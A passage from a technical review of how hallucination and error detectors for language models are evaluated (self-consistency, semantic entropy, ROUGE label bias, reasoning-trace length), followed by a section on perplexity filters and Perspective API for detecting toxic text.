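In a long text, the model's own earlier sentences can have a similar effect. If a biography names the wrong university, the model may then invent a supervisor and a thesis that fit the mistake. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models against the web and compared the first claim in each run of unsupported claims with the rest of the run. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower on the later claims, which outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one. An operator who checks only the claims with the highest entropy is therefore more likely to find the start of an invented story than the rest of it, and should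 reread what follows each error.

### What reasoning does to wrong answers

Models that reason before answering also differ from other models in their training, so comparing two separate models can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which can answer with or without a chain of reasoning from the same weights, the numbers set during training. The main comparison used the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, each with reasoning on and off, and four other models served as a check. Each of these eight configurations answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, producing 74,944 samples.

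Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and nₐ is the number of those that give answer a. If five wrong answers split 4 and 1, the index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4), or 0.6. The index is 1 if all five are the same and 0 if all five differ.

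With reasoning on, the average index rose in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
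| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

If the switch had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, the probability of the index rising in all ten would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, and four of the differences are small enough to be chance on their own, so their consistent direction is the evidence. The index could also rise because reasoning solves the easier problems and leaves those with one tempting wrong answer, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems. A preference for certain option positions can't easily explain the result either, since the weights and options were the same in both modes.

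Reasoning made the models' errors more alike, but it also made the models wrong less often. On average, fewer than half of the eight samples were correct on 36.9 percent of problems without reasoning and 13.6 percent with it. Voting can do little harm on the other problems, where at least half of the samples are already correct, so with reasoning there were far fewer problems on which the similarity of errors could matter.

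Agreement between samples remained a good detector of errors in this study. On MATH-500, the share of samples that agreed had an AUROC of 0.95 for the 8B model without reasoning and 0.92 with reasoning. On the other four benchmarks combined, the AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.81. The 32B model showed the same small decline with reasoning. These figures are much better than the results on self-consistent errors because they cover all the errors a model makes, many of which still vary between samples.

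Multiple-choice questions limit any such score because a model can be right by chance. Gemma-3-12B, one of the other models, got 38.6 percent of its usable answers on GPQA Diamond right. If it reliably answered some questions correctly and picked evenly at random among four options on the rest, the reliable share was about 18 percent, and more than half of its correct answers were right by chance. Nothing in the model's output can distinguish the random picks that were right from those that were wrong, so by Althoubi's calculation no detector of this kind could exceed an AUROC of 0.735, and agreement reached 0.605.

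### Voting, with and without confidence

Many systems use agreement to choose an answer as well as to judge it. They sample several answers and return the most common one, which is called self-consistency or majority voting. This improves accuracy when the model's most probable answer is right and reduces it when that answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 percent, a vote among three samples is right only 35.2 percent of the time (0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6), and larger votes do worse.

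Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples per problem. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6 percent of problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because large gains on a few problems outweighed the losses on many. Both models are small and score close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so these are difficult conditions for voting. On MATH-500, where the models in Althoubi's study were mostly right, voting among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning.

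Althoubi tested seven ways of giving confident answers more weight in the vote, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain majority voting. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5 percent of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3 percent of cases.

One reason may be that confidence in the final token is little help in judging which of several chains of reasoning is correct. Bahuguna compared the probability of the option letter the model chose with that of the next most probable letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically at least 700 million times as probable, since it followed from the reasoning already written. Across different questions, high confidence was slightly more common among right answers than wrong ones. But there was no clear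 difference among samples for the same question, which are the samples compared in a vote.

Turning on a model's reasoning can even reverse how a signal relates to correctness. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicted correctness from six signals, including agreement, answer length and the log-probability of the answer. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, log-probability had a weight of +0.129, so a more probable answer counted as more likely to be right. With reasoning on, the weight was −0.176, so a more probable answer counted as more likely to be wrong. These weights come from a single fit without error margins, and each depends on the other five signals. The 32B model's weight was negative in both modes. Still, an operator who sets up a detector with reasoning off can't assume that its signals will relate to correctness in the same direction with reasoning on.

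A safer use of agreement is deciding when to stop sampling, which saves computing. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the answers reach a consensus. It needed 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, and the final answers were wrong just as often. The rule works even where agreement is poor evidence of truth, because more samples would only have repeated the same answer.

### A second model as checker

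Sampling more answers from the same model can't expose an error that it always repeats, but another model may not make that error. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently made the same error, Llama 3.1 70B also consistently made that error on only 9.6 percent.

They used this to build a better detector. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a small classifier uses the second model's internal states to estimate whether the answer is wrong. A program then combines this estimate with one from the first model's internal states. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. In a separate test on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, all the second models they tried helped, including two with only 3 billion parameters, and the largest gain came from a larger model of a different family. The method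 requires labelled answers for training and access to both models' internal states. A customer who receives only text would have to compare the two models' answers instead.

Other studies found much more overlap between models' wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, even those from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right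 on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

These figures are compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6 percent because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted only cases where both models were wrong, and the models had just three wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors, and the second model, which was five times as large, could also answer correctly, give a different wrong answer or vary between samples. This suggests that a second model helps mainly by correctly answering questions the first gets wrong.

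Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated, and gets 100 wrong. A second model answers the same questions and disagrees with 50 of the 900 true answers. On the 100 questions the first model got wrong, the second is right on 60, repeats the same error on 24, and makes a different error on 16. Disagreement between the models therefore flags 126 answers, of which 76 are false. Of the 874 unflagged answers, 24 are false, or 2.7 percent. Now suppose the questions are harder, so that the second model is right on only 10 of those 100 and repeats the same error on 78. Then 78 of the 928 unflagged answers are false, or 8.4 percent, which is hardly better than the 10 percent for all answers. To know which case applies, an operator has to take a sample of the answers on which the two models agree and check it against an outside source.

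## Can length or word overlap show whether an answer is correct?

A model's answer is easiest to check when a correct answer is already stored, because a program can quickly count the words the two share. Researchers have often used such overlap scores to label models' answers as right or wrong, and then used those labels to test detectors of wrong answers. But overlap scores depend on an answer's length as well as its content, and so do the scores of many detectors. As a result, some detectors have looked much better than they are.

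### How ROUGE-L works

ROUGE is a family of overlap scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for evaluating summaries. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, ignoring any other words in between. Dividing the length of this sequence by the number of words in the reference answer gives the recall, and dividing it by the number of words in the model's answer gives the precision. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

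F1 = 2L / (m + n)

Here L is the number of words in the shared sequence, and m and n are the numbers of words in the two texts.

Suppose the reference answer is "The drug is safe for children under five" and the model writes "The drug is unsafe for children under five". Each sentence has eight words, and seven of them match in order, so the F1 score for word overlap is 14/16, or 0.875. A perfect copy would score 1. The correct paraphrase "Children aged four and below can take it without risk" shares only the word "children" with the reference and scores 2/18, or 0.11.

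To decide whether an answer is correct, researchers choose a threshold score and count every answer below it as wrong. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, list six earlier studies of detectors that used ROUGE-L, with thresholds from 0.1 to 1. At a threshold of 0.3, the false statement about the drug counts as correct and the true one counts as wrong.

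A correct answer can also fail just for being long. If the reference is a single word and the answer contains it, F1 is 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of words in the answer. A six-word answer scores 0.29 and fails at a threshold of 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference was "1813", and the model named the author and the year in a twelve-word sentence, which scores 0.15. In another example from the paper, the reference was "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the wrong answer scores 0.5 and passes.

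BLEU, a common score from machine translation, counts matching words and short phrases, so it also misses synonyms. BERTScore, another common score, uses a small language model to represent each token as a list of numbers that depends on its context. It then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. This gives some credit for synonyms, but "safe" and "unsafe" appear in much the same contexts, so their representations may also be similar.

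### ROUGE against human verdicts

Janiak and colleagues checked ROUGE-L on 200 answers that Mistral-7B gave to questions from Google searches. Three people rated each answer. An answer failed ROUGE-L if its F1 was below 0.3. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, compared the meaning of each answer with the reference.

As a detector of wrong answers, ROUGE-L had a recall of 0.957, so it rejected nearly all the answers that people considered wrong. Its precision was only 0.401, so most of its rejections were mistaken. The LLM judge had the same recall and a precision of 0.736. For 200 answers, these figures correspond to 70 wrong answers and 130 right ones. Both methods caught 67 of the 70, but ROUGE-L also rejected 100 of the right answers, while the judge rejected 24. (In places, the paper's text describes ROUGE's precision as high and says that it misses many errors, which contradicts the paper's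 own table.)

Janiak and colleagues chose these 200 answers to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge conflicted, which makes both look worse than they would on ordinary answers. They also compared ROUGE with the judge on all the answers to three sets of questions. ROUGE's precision averaged 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B when the prompts contained no sample answers. Its AUROC was 0.83 and 0.88 respectively, so ROUGE does help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when the answers are short facts.

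BLEU and BERTScore did worse, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.77. At the threshold used, BLEU did no better than rejecting every Llama answer would have. It rejected 98 percent of the answers that the judge considered wrong, but only 54 percent of its rejections were correct, and about 54 percent of all the answers were wrong.

### How ROUGE labels flatter detectors

If ROUGE labels are wrong mainly for long answers, a detector can score well against them by recognising long answers. Janiak and colleagues tested this by scoring the same detectors twice, once against ROUGE labels and once against the LLM judge's. The results for Mistral on the Google questions were as follows:

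| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| eRank | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| EigenScore | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |

EigenScore and eRank are white-box methods that measure how spread out the model's internal states are. With ROUGE labels, counting words seemed an excellent way to find errors. Semantic entropy ranked last of the five methods with those labels but first with the judge's labels.

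The paper reports that perplexity's AUROC fell by 45.9 percent, from 0.852 to 0.584, but that percentage is the difference divided by the lower number. Relative to the starting value, the drop is about 31 percent. The fall was much larger for Mistral than for Llama, whose average AUROC for perplexity rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725. One likely reason is that ROUGE was less accurate on Mistral's answers. On the Google questions, ROUGE accepted 7.8 percent of Mistral's answers, while the LLM judge accepted 39.0 percent. For Llama, the figures were 24.2 and 43.2 percent.

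The researchers adapted eRank themselves as a new way of detecting hallucinations. It looked promising with the ROUGE labels but was not consistently useful with the judge's labels. They present this as an example of how a poor label can mislead people who are developing a method.

Giving the models five sample questions with short answers reduced the problem. For Mistral on trivia questions, the share of answers that ROUGE accepted rose from 29.0 to 53.8 percent, while the share that the judge accepted rose only from 64.8 to 69.7 percent. Most of the increase in ROUGE's share therefore came from matching the format of the reference answers.

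In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added words without adding any claims. They then measured an unnamed detector's AUROC against ROUGE labels. On the Google questions, it rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. The way F1 is calculated may explain the rise. "Published in 1813" scores 0.5 against the reference "1813", but "Published in 1813. Published in 1813." scores 0.29, which falls below the threshold for a correct answer. Repetition leaves only the shortest answers above the threshold, so the labels depend even more on length, and a length-sensitive detector appears to improve.

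### Random errors and shared bias

Imperfect labels can still be useful for comparing detectors. Santilli and colleagues proved that how much label errors distort the comparison depends on whether the errors are related to the detector's scores.

Suppose first that they are unrelated. AUROC compares an answer labelled wrong with an answer labelled right, and there are three possibilities. If both labels are correct, the detector ranks the pair properly with a probability equal to its true AUROC, A. If both labels are incorrect, the pair is the wrong way round, and the probability is 1 − A. If just one label is incorrect, the two answers are really both right or both wrong, so the detector has an even chance. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Adding up the cases gives

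measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

If a and b are both 0.9, the last factor is 0.8. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 then appears to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.66. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the better detector still scores higher, apart from chance variation in any finite test.

A detector can have a high measured AUROC without detecting errors if the labels share its bias. Suppose there are two short answers and two long ones, with one right and one wrong answer of each length. A detector that scores longer answers as riskier has a true AUROC of 0.5, because length and correctness are unrelated here. If a rule labels every long answer wrong and every short answer right, the detector's ranking matches the labels perfectly and its measured AUROC is 1. Adding more answers in the same proportions would not change either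 value.

The bias can also make a detector look worse than it is. This happens when the detector gives long answers lower risk scores but the labels mark long answers as incorrect. The labels alone can therefore change which of two detectors ranks higher.

Answer length unintentionally affects many detectors. The probability of a whole answer tends to fall as the answer gets longer, so scores based on that probability can fall too. Even perplexity can vary with length, for example if the later words of a sentence are easier to predict than the first ones.

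Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods on four models and four datasets, changing only how they labelled the answers. The ranking of the methods changed with the label. To find out which labels to trust, they asked four people to assess each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each of three datasets. The raters judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference and were told to ignore their own knowledge, so an error in the reference would carry over into their verdicts.

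An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to assess whether two texts are consistent, agreed best with the raters. Most overlap and similarity scores agreed poorly, and some showed no agreement at the thresholds earlier studies used. The best threshold also differed between datasets, so a value that works for trivia may fail on other datasets.

ROUGE-L recall ranked just behind the two models when every word of the reference had to appear in the answer in order. Recall is the number of matched words divided by the length of the reference, so extra words in the answer don't lower it. A model can therefore score well by giving several answers at once. If the reference is "Canberra", the reply "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" has a recall of 1.

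Removing the bias towards short answers doesn't remove every shared bias. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words could both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the overlap with the reference, so a detector would again score well by agreeing with the label's mistakes. An LLM judge may also have biases, including a preference for longer answers, and if the same model is part of the detector, the two are likely to make the same errors. Detectors trained on labelled examples have a related problem. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that leading white-box methods did no better than simple linear classifiers after controlling for a misleading pattern in the data, and that all the methods performed close to chance on unfamiliar data.

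### Do wrong answers tend to be longer?

Even with better labels, length may say something about correctness. Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer and more variable in length. They suggest that a model adds context to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. They then compared three measures of length with six detectors, using the LLM judge's labels and prompts with five sample answers. The AUROCs, averaged over three datasets, were:

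| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Entropy over wordings, adjusted for length | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| EigenScore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| eRank | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| LogDet | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Variation in length over ten answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |

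The paper concludes that length performs about as well as complex detectors. Santilli and colleagues also used LLM judges for their labels, but length performed worst in their results.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the first study too, the length of a single Llama answer did worse than five of the six detectors, and no measure of length beat semantic entropy for either model. For Llama, single-answer length beat only LogDet, another white-box method, which Santilli and colleagues didn't test. The strongest length result for Llama, 0.75, comes from the variation in length over ten answers, whereas Santilli and colleagues measured only the length of single answers. Variation in length is a crude measure of disagreement among the answers. When a model's uncertainty about a name is low, it may write the name each time, and when its uncertainty is high, it may write a name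 once and a long explanation the next time.

The studies still differ on Mistral, where the length of one answer beat three of the six detectors. The choice of model can't fully explain this, because Santilli and colleagues included the same version of Mistral among their four models, and three of the four datasets had the same names in both studies. The instructions may matter more. Janiak and colleagues asked for an answer "as briefly as possible" and showed samples such as "Paris" and "Seven", but the models often ignored this, so an unusually long reply could be a sign of a wrong answer. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which leaves less room for length to vary.

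The first study provides some evidence for this. Removing the sample answers from the prompt made the format less definite and lowered the AUROC of a single answer's length on the same questions, from 0.67 to 0.64 for Llama and from 0.69 to 0.64 for Mistral.

Refusals may also have contributed. Janiak and colleagues counted them as hallucinations, although a reply such as "I don't know" contains no false statement. With the sample answers in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 Google questions, and these refusals made up about 27 percent of the replies counted as wrong. A one-sentence refusal is longer than an answer like "Paris", so length could identify many refusals without detecting any falsehood. In the second study, a one-sentence refusal would be about as long as a one-sentence answer. But refusals can't explain the result for Mistral, which refused only 117 of the same questions.

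The studies also used different judges and sampling settings, and neither varied the requested format while holding everything else fixed. They support checking an answer that is much longer than the format calls for, but not a general rule that longer answers are false. Someone who asks for a detailed explanation will get a long answer whether or not it is right.

### The length of a reasoning trace

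Some models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and the length of this text, called the reasoning trace, can also be measured. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested trace length on six models derived from Qwen2.5, using ten datasets and three prompts. On average, its AUROC was within about three points (on a scale of 100) of the AUROC they got by asking the model to state its confidence.

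For OpenThinker2-32B, one of the larger models, the AUROC of trace length averaged 0.73, ranging from 0.62 on difficult graduate-level questions to 0.81 on trivia. The probability of the whole output did slightly better, at 0.74, but measuring it requires access to token probabilities. Devic and colleagues also put trace length and the model's stated confidence on the same scale and added them. For the four larger models, the sum beat each measure alone in 110 of 120 comparisons.

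A longer trace may signal uncertainty because it contains more points at which the model considers an alternative. Words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" are called forking tokens. The model's entropy is typically high at these tokens, and the text could continue in very different ways. For OpenThinker2-32B, counting occurrences of the 50 tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well as measuring length.

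Althoubi's study, which compared models with reasoning on and off, casts doubt on this explanation. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging expressions had an AUROC of 0.81. After Althoubi removed the part that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Hedging seems to have been predictive because longer texts contain more hedges.

The two studies also differ on where the length signal comes from. Devic and colleagues found it weak before reasoning training, with an average AUROC of 0.56 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and concluded that the training creates it. In Althoubi's results on MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.87 for models that reasoned and 0.88 for those that didn't. Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest value, 0.93.

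The findings may conflict because the answers took different forms. Devic and colleagues mostly used factual and multiple-choice questions, on which an ordinary model writes a short reply whether the question is easy or hard. In open-ended mathematics, even a model without reasoning training writes out its working, which can be long or short. In Althoubi's study, the AUROC for length ranged from 0.76 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, with the highest value on AMC, a set of competition problems. On multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.80.

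The bias that Santilli and colleagues describe doesn't explain these high values, because Althoubi's program compared only the final number or option letter with the reference and so didn't penalize long solutions. The exception was in the multiple-choice results, where the program counted a reply as wrong if it couldn't extract a valid option, and such replies tended to be long.

Length was also the signal that carried over least well to other tests. Its AUROC was between 0.079 and 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH-500, depending on the model. Unfamiliar problems don't fully explain the drop, because the four included AMC, where length did best of all. Two of the four were multiple-choice tests, on which length varies less and lucky guesses limit every detector. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes comparing a trace's expressions of doubt with its explicit self-checks,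 also describes trace length as inconsistent across models.

### Separating length from difficulty

Models make more mistakes on hard problems, which also take more steps to solve. That alone is enough for longer answers to be wrong more often, even if length doesn't help identify which answers to hard problems are wrong.

Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions with short traces and a 5 percent error rate, and 500 hard questions with long traces and a 40 percent error rate. Within each group, length is unrelated to correctness. The model gives 225 wrong answers, 200 of them to hard questions, and 775 right answers, 475 of them to easy questions. Pairing every wrong answer with every right one gives a wrong hard answer and a right easy one in 54 percent of pairs, so the wrong answer has the longer trace. In 4 percent, the wrong answer is to an easy question and the right one is to a hard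 question, so the wrong answer has the shorter trace. In the remaining 41 percent, both answers come from the same group, and either is equally likely to have the longer trace. The wrong answer therefore has the longer trace in about 75 percent of pairs, which is an AUROC of about 0.75. An operator could use length to send hard questions to an expert, but not to decide which answers to the hard questions are correct.

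Devic and colleagues tried to test whether question difficulty alone explains the link between length and correctness. They gave OpenThinker2-32B 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty. The reasoning traces of correct answers grew longer as difficulty rose, as expected if harder problems need more work. But length still predicted correctness better than chance among questions of the same level, so it provided some information beyond the difficulty rating. How much is uncertain, because GPT-4o's ratings are only a rough guide to what another model finds hard, and questions at the same level can still differ in difficulty.

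They also tested whether the training method causes the effect. GRPO, a common way of rewarding correct reasoning, divides the reward or penalty for an answer by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This could teach a model to make its wrong answers longer. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a version of GRPO without this division, length had an average AUROC of 0.59, about the same as with ordinary GRPO.

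Newer models also tend to produce longer reasoning traces when they are wrong. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on four benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning and facts. The median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. Length alone had an average AUROC of 0.686, slightly above the 0.678 for semantic entropy, which required ten answers to each question.

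They then sorted the answers into ten groups of similar length and measured each detector within the groups. Length fell to 0.524, close to guessing, as expected when the answers being compared are similar in length. Semantic entropy lost only 0.018, so most of its information was independent of length. TokUR, which runs the model five times and adds up its uncertainty over all the tokens, had scored higher than both before the sorting, at 0.696, but lost 0.094. This kind of comparison shows whether a detector that needs more computation adds information beyond a word count.

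Braun and colleagues tested what happens to a score when only the length changes, which sorting existing answers can't show. They had Gemma 4 answer 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, with an empty reasoning trace. They then filled the trace with a counting sequence ("1, 2, 3" and so on) of up to 20,000 tokens, followed by the same answer. At every length, they checked that the model would still choose that answer.

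When a counting sequence was added as filler, scores that sum uncertainty over the tokens rose, because each number added a little. Scores that average uncertainty, including average token probability and entropy, moved towards the value for the counting sequence. For example, if each filler token has a negative log-probability of 0.001, 20,000 of them add 20 to the total, which makes the answer look very uncertain, but bring the average close to 0.001, which makes it look almost certain. Braun and colleagues' own measure, which uses the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning, changed only modestly.

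The experiment shows that extra tokens can move a detector's score a long way in either direction while the answer remains correct. Counting is not reasoning, though, and a trace that grows because the model keeps finding contradictions may well be a warning. An operator who uses trace length should therefore compare each trace with others from the same model on the same kind of task. Five thousand tokens may be normal for a competition problem, but for a question about the colour of snow they would be a reason to check the answer.

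## Can statistical scores recognise toxic or abusive text?

Developers also use scores to find insults, threats, hate speech and pornography, both when they clean web pages for training a model and when they grade the finished model's output. Most of the evidence comes from web pages and online comments, but it matters for AI-generated text too, because developers often use the same scores for both tasks.

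### Perplexity as a filter

To filter pages by perplexity, developers train a small language model on one kind of text and measure how poorly it predicts each new page. If the model is trained on clean text such as Wikipedia, a high perplexity means that the page is unlike clean text, and the filter removes it. If the model is trained on abusive or pornographic text, a low perplexity is the warning sign, because the page resembles that text.

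Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box*, tested the first version on 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training text. They divided the pages into three equal groups by perplexity, then searched them for sexual and hateful content using word lists and two hate speech classifiers, HateSonar and Delimit. The classifiers had been trained on labelled posts from social media and web forums.

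| Content | Share of lowest-perplexity pages | Share of highest-perplexity pages |
|---|---|---|
| Ten or more sexual terms | 0.08% | 1.98% |
| Three or more hateful terms | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| Hate speech according to HateSonar | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| Hate speech according to Delimit | 5.77% | 5.66% |

Combined with the figures for the whole sample, these shares imply that deleting the highest-perplexity third of pages would remove about 90 percent of pages with ten or more sexual terms, but only 36 to 43 percent of pages with signs of hate speech. Deleting a third of the pages at random would remove about 33 percent of each. A page full of pornographic keywords looks nothing like an encyclopedia, but a racist essay can consist of ordinary, grammatical sentences. The hate speech figures are rough because they come from automatic methods that often disagreed. For example, many of the pages Delimit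 flagged were violent pornography.

Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, tried the opposite approach after ordinary classifiers had failed. They first trained classifiers on tweets labelled as harmful or harmless. Two of these did well on other tweets, with average F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.89, but labelled 78.7 and 74.8 percent of a sample of web pages as harmful. Those shares are far too high to be credible, and the classifiers probably failed because web pages look so different from tweets.

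They then trained a simple word-sequence model on 23,702 pages already labelled as adult content, and flagged every page whose perplexity fell below a threshold. (The abstract describes selecting documents above the threshold, which makes sense only if those are the ones to keep.) This method flagged between 0.49 and 1.01 percent of the sample, depending on the threshold.

Jansen and colleagues considered this result more realistic, but a plausible total doesn't show that the method flagged the right pages. In a file that had supplied some of the training pages, the method found all 28 pages already labelled adult. In a file not used in training, it found only 4 of 31 and flagged 1,225 pages without the label. (The paper's table swaps the names of the two kinds of error, as its text makes clear.) Some of those 1,225 may be adult pages that the earlier labelling missed, but the counts don't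 show how many.

The highest threshold was a perplexity of 13.51. The best of Jurafsky and Martin's newspaper models, which are of the same simple type, had a perplexity of 109 on new text from the same newspaper, so a page that scores below 13.51 probably shares long passages with the training pages. Because those pages were all adult content, the model never learned what a threat or a racist essay looks like. Both versions of the filter measure how closely a page resembles a known genre. They can therefore find only harmful text that belongs to that genre or, in the first version, that looks unlike clean text.

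### What training-data filters use now

Some developers kept using the second version for several years. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) describes removing every page with a perplexity below 5 under a model trained on adult content, and the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar filter. Other developers now use perplexity for simpler tasks. *Fanar* (2025) describes using it to remove advertisements and noise from the data for an Arabic model, and using a classifier for offensive language. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a collection of openly licensed text, describes using a similar probability score to find badly scanned documents and two classifiers to find toxic ones.

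A related idea is to keep only pages that a classifier rates as similar to good writing, in the hope that this also removes toxic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out*, tested this on web pages that mention named people. A filter trained to prefer text like Wikipedia removed 15 percent of all sentences but only 9.5 percent of those that other filters flagged as toxic, so the proportion of flagged sentences rose slightly.

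Most of the recent filters that developers describe look for harmful text directly, using word lists, lists of banned websites or trained classifiers. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German model, combines a website blocklist with a limit on the proportion of profane words, so that a single swear word doesn't remove a whole page. For a much larger model, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists keyword rules, matching against known illegal files and model-based classifiers among the measures the company may use to remove illegal content.

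These methods don't all flag the same text. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared two classifiers that developers had used to clean large training collections. One flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that the other flagged, so the choice of classifier partly determines what counts as toxic.

### How Perspective API scores a comment

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website or researcher sends it a comment and receives a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw trained the model on comments that people had rated for toxicity to predict those ratings, so a high score means that readers would probably find the comment toxic.

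*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Of these, 83 compared other classifiers against it, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data. The remaining 18 were critiques.

The review found problems with what the score means. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. But its instructions let raters label a comment toxic for either reason alone, so a rude joke could count even if it would drive nobody away. Jigsaw also assumes that toxic comments repel people. In one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them, which suggests that such content can also hold readers'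 attention.

Jigsaw calibrated its toxicity score on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, so on a forum where toxic comments are rare, a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80 percent chance that a comment is toxic. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. A language model's answer that became abusive only after that point could therefore receive a low toxicity score.

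### Dialect, identity, quotation and polite hostility

Perspective tends to wrongly flag certain kinds of harmless text. In an early test, its developer, Jigsaw, found that sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high scores just for naming an identity. Jigsaw published the problem and held a public competition to reduce it. Later studies covered by the review found that the service also flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. It misclassified counterspeech as hate, although people who argue against abuse often have to quote or describe it.

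Perspective also missed hostility expressed without rude words. It systematically failed to detect implicit hate speech, which a reader can recognise only with some background knowledge. Its F1 score for finding political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress was at most 0.33 at any threshold. A detector with that score might, for example, find a third of the uncivil tweets and be wrong in two thirds of its alarms. Incivility isn't quite what Perspective was trained to find, but many researchers have used its scores to measure incivility or hate speech without mentioning the difference.

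The language of a comment also affects its score. The service scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

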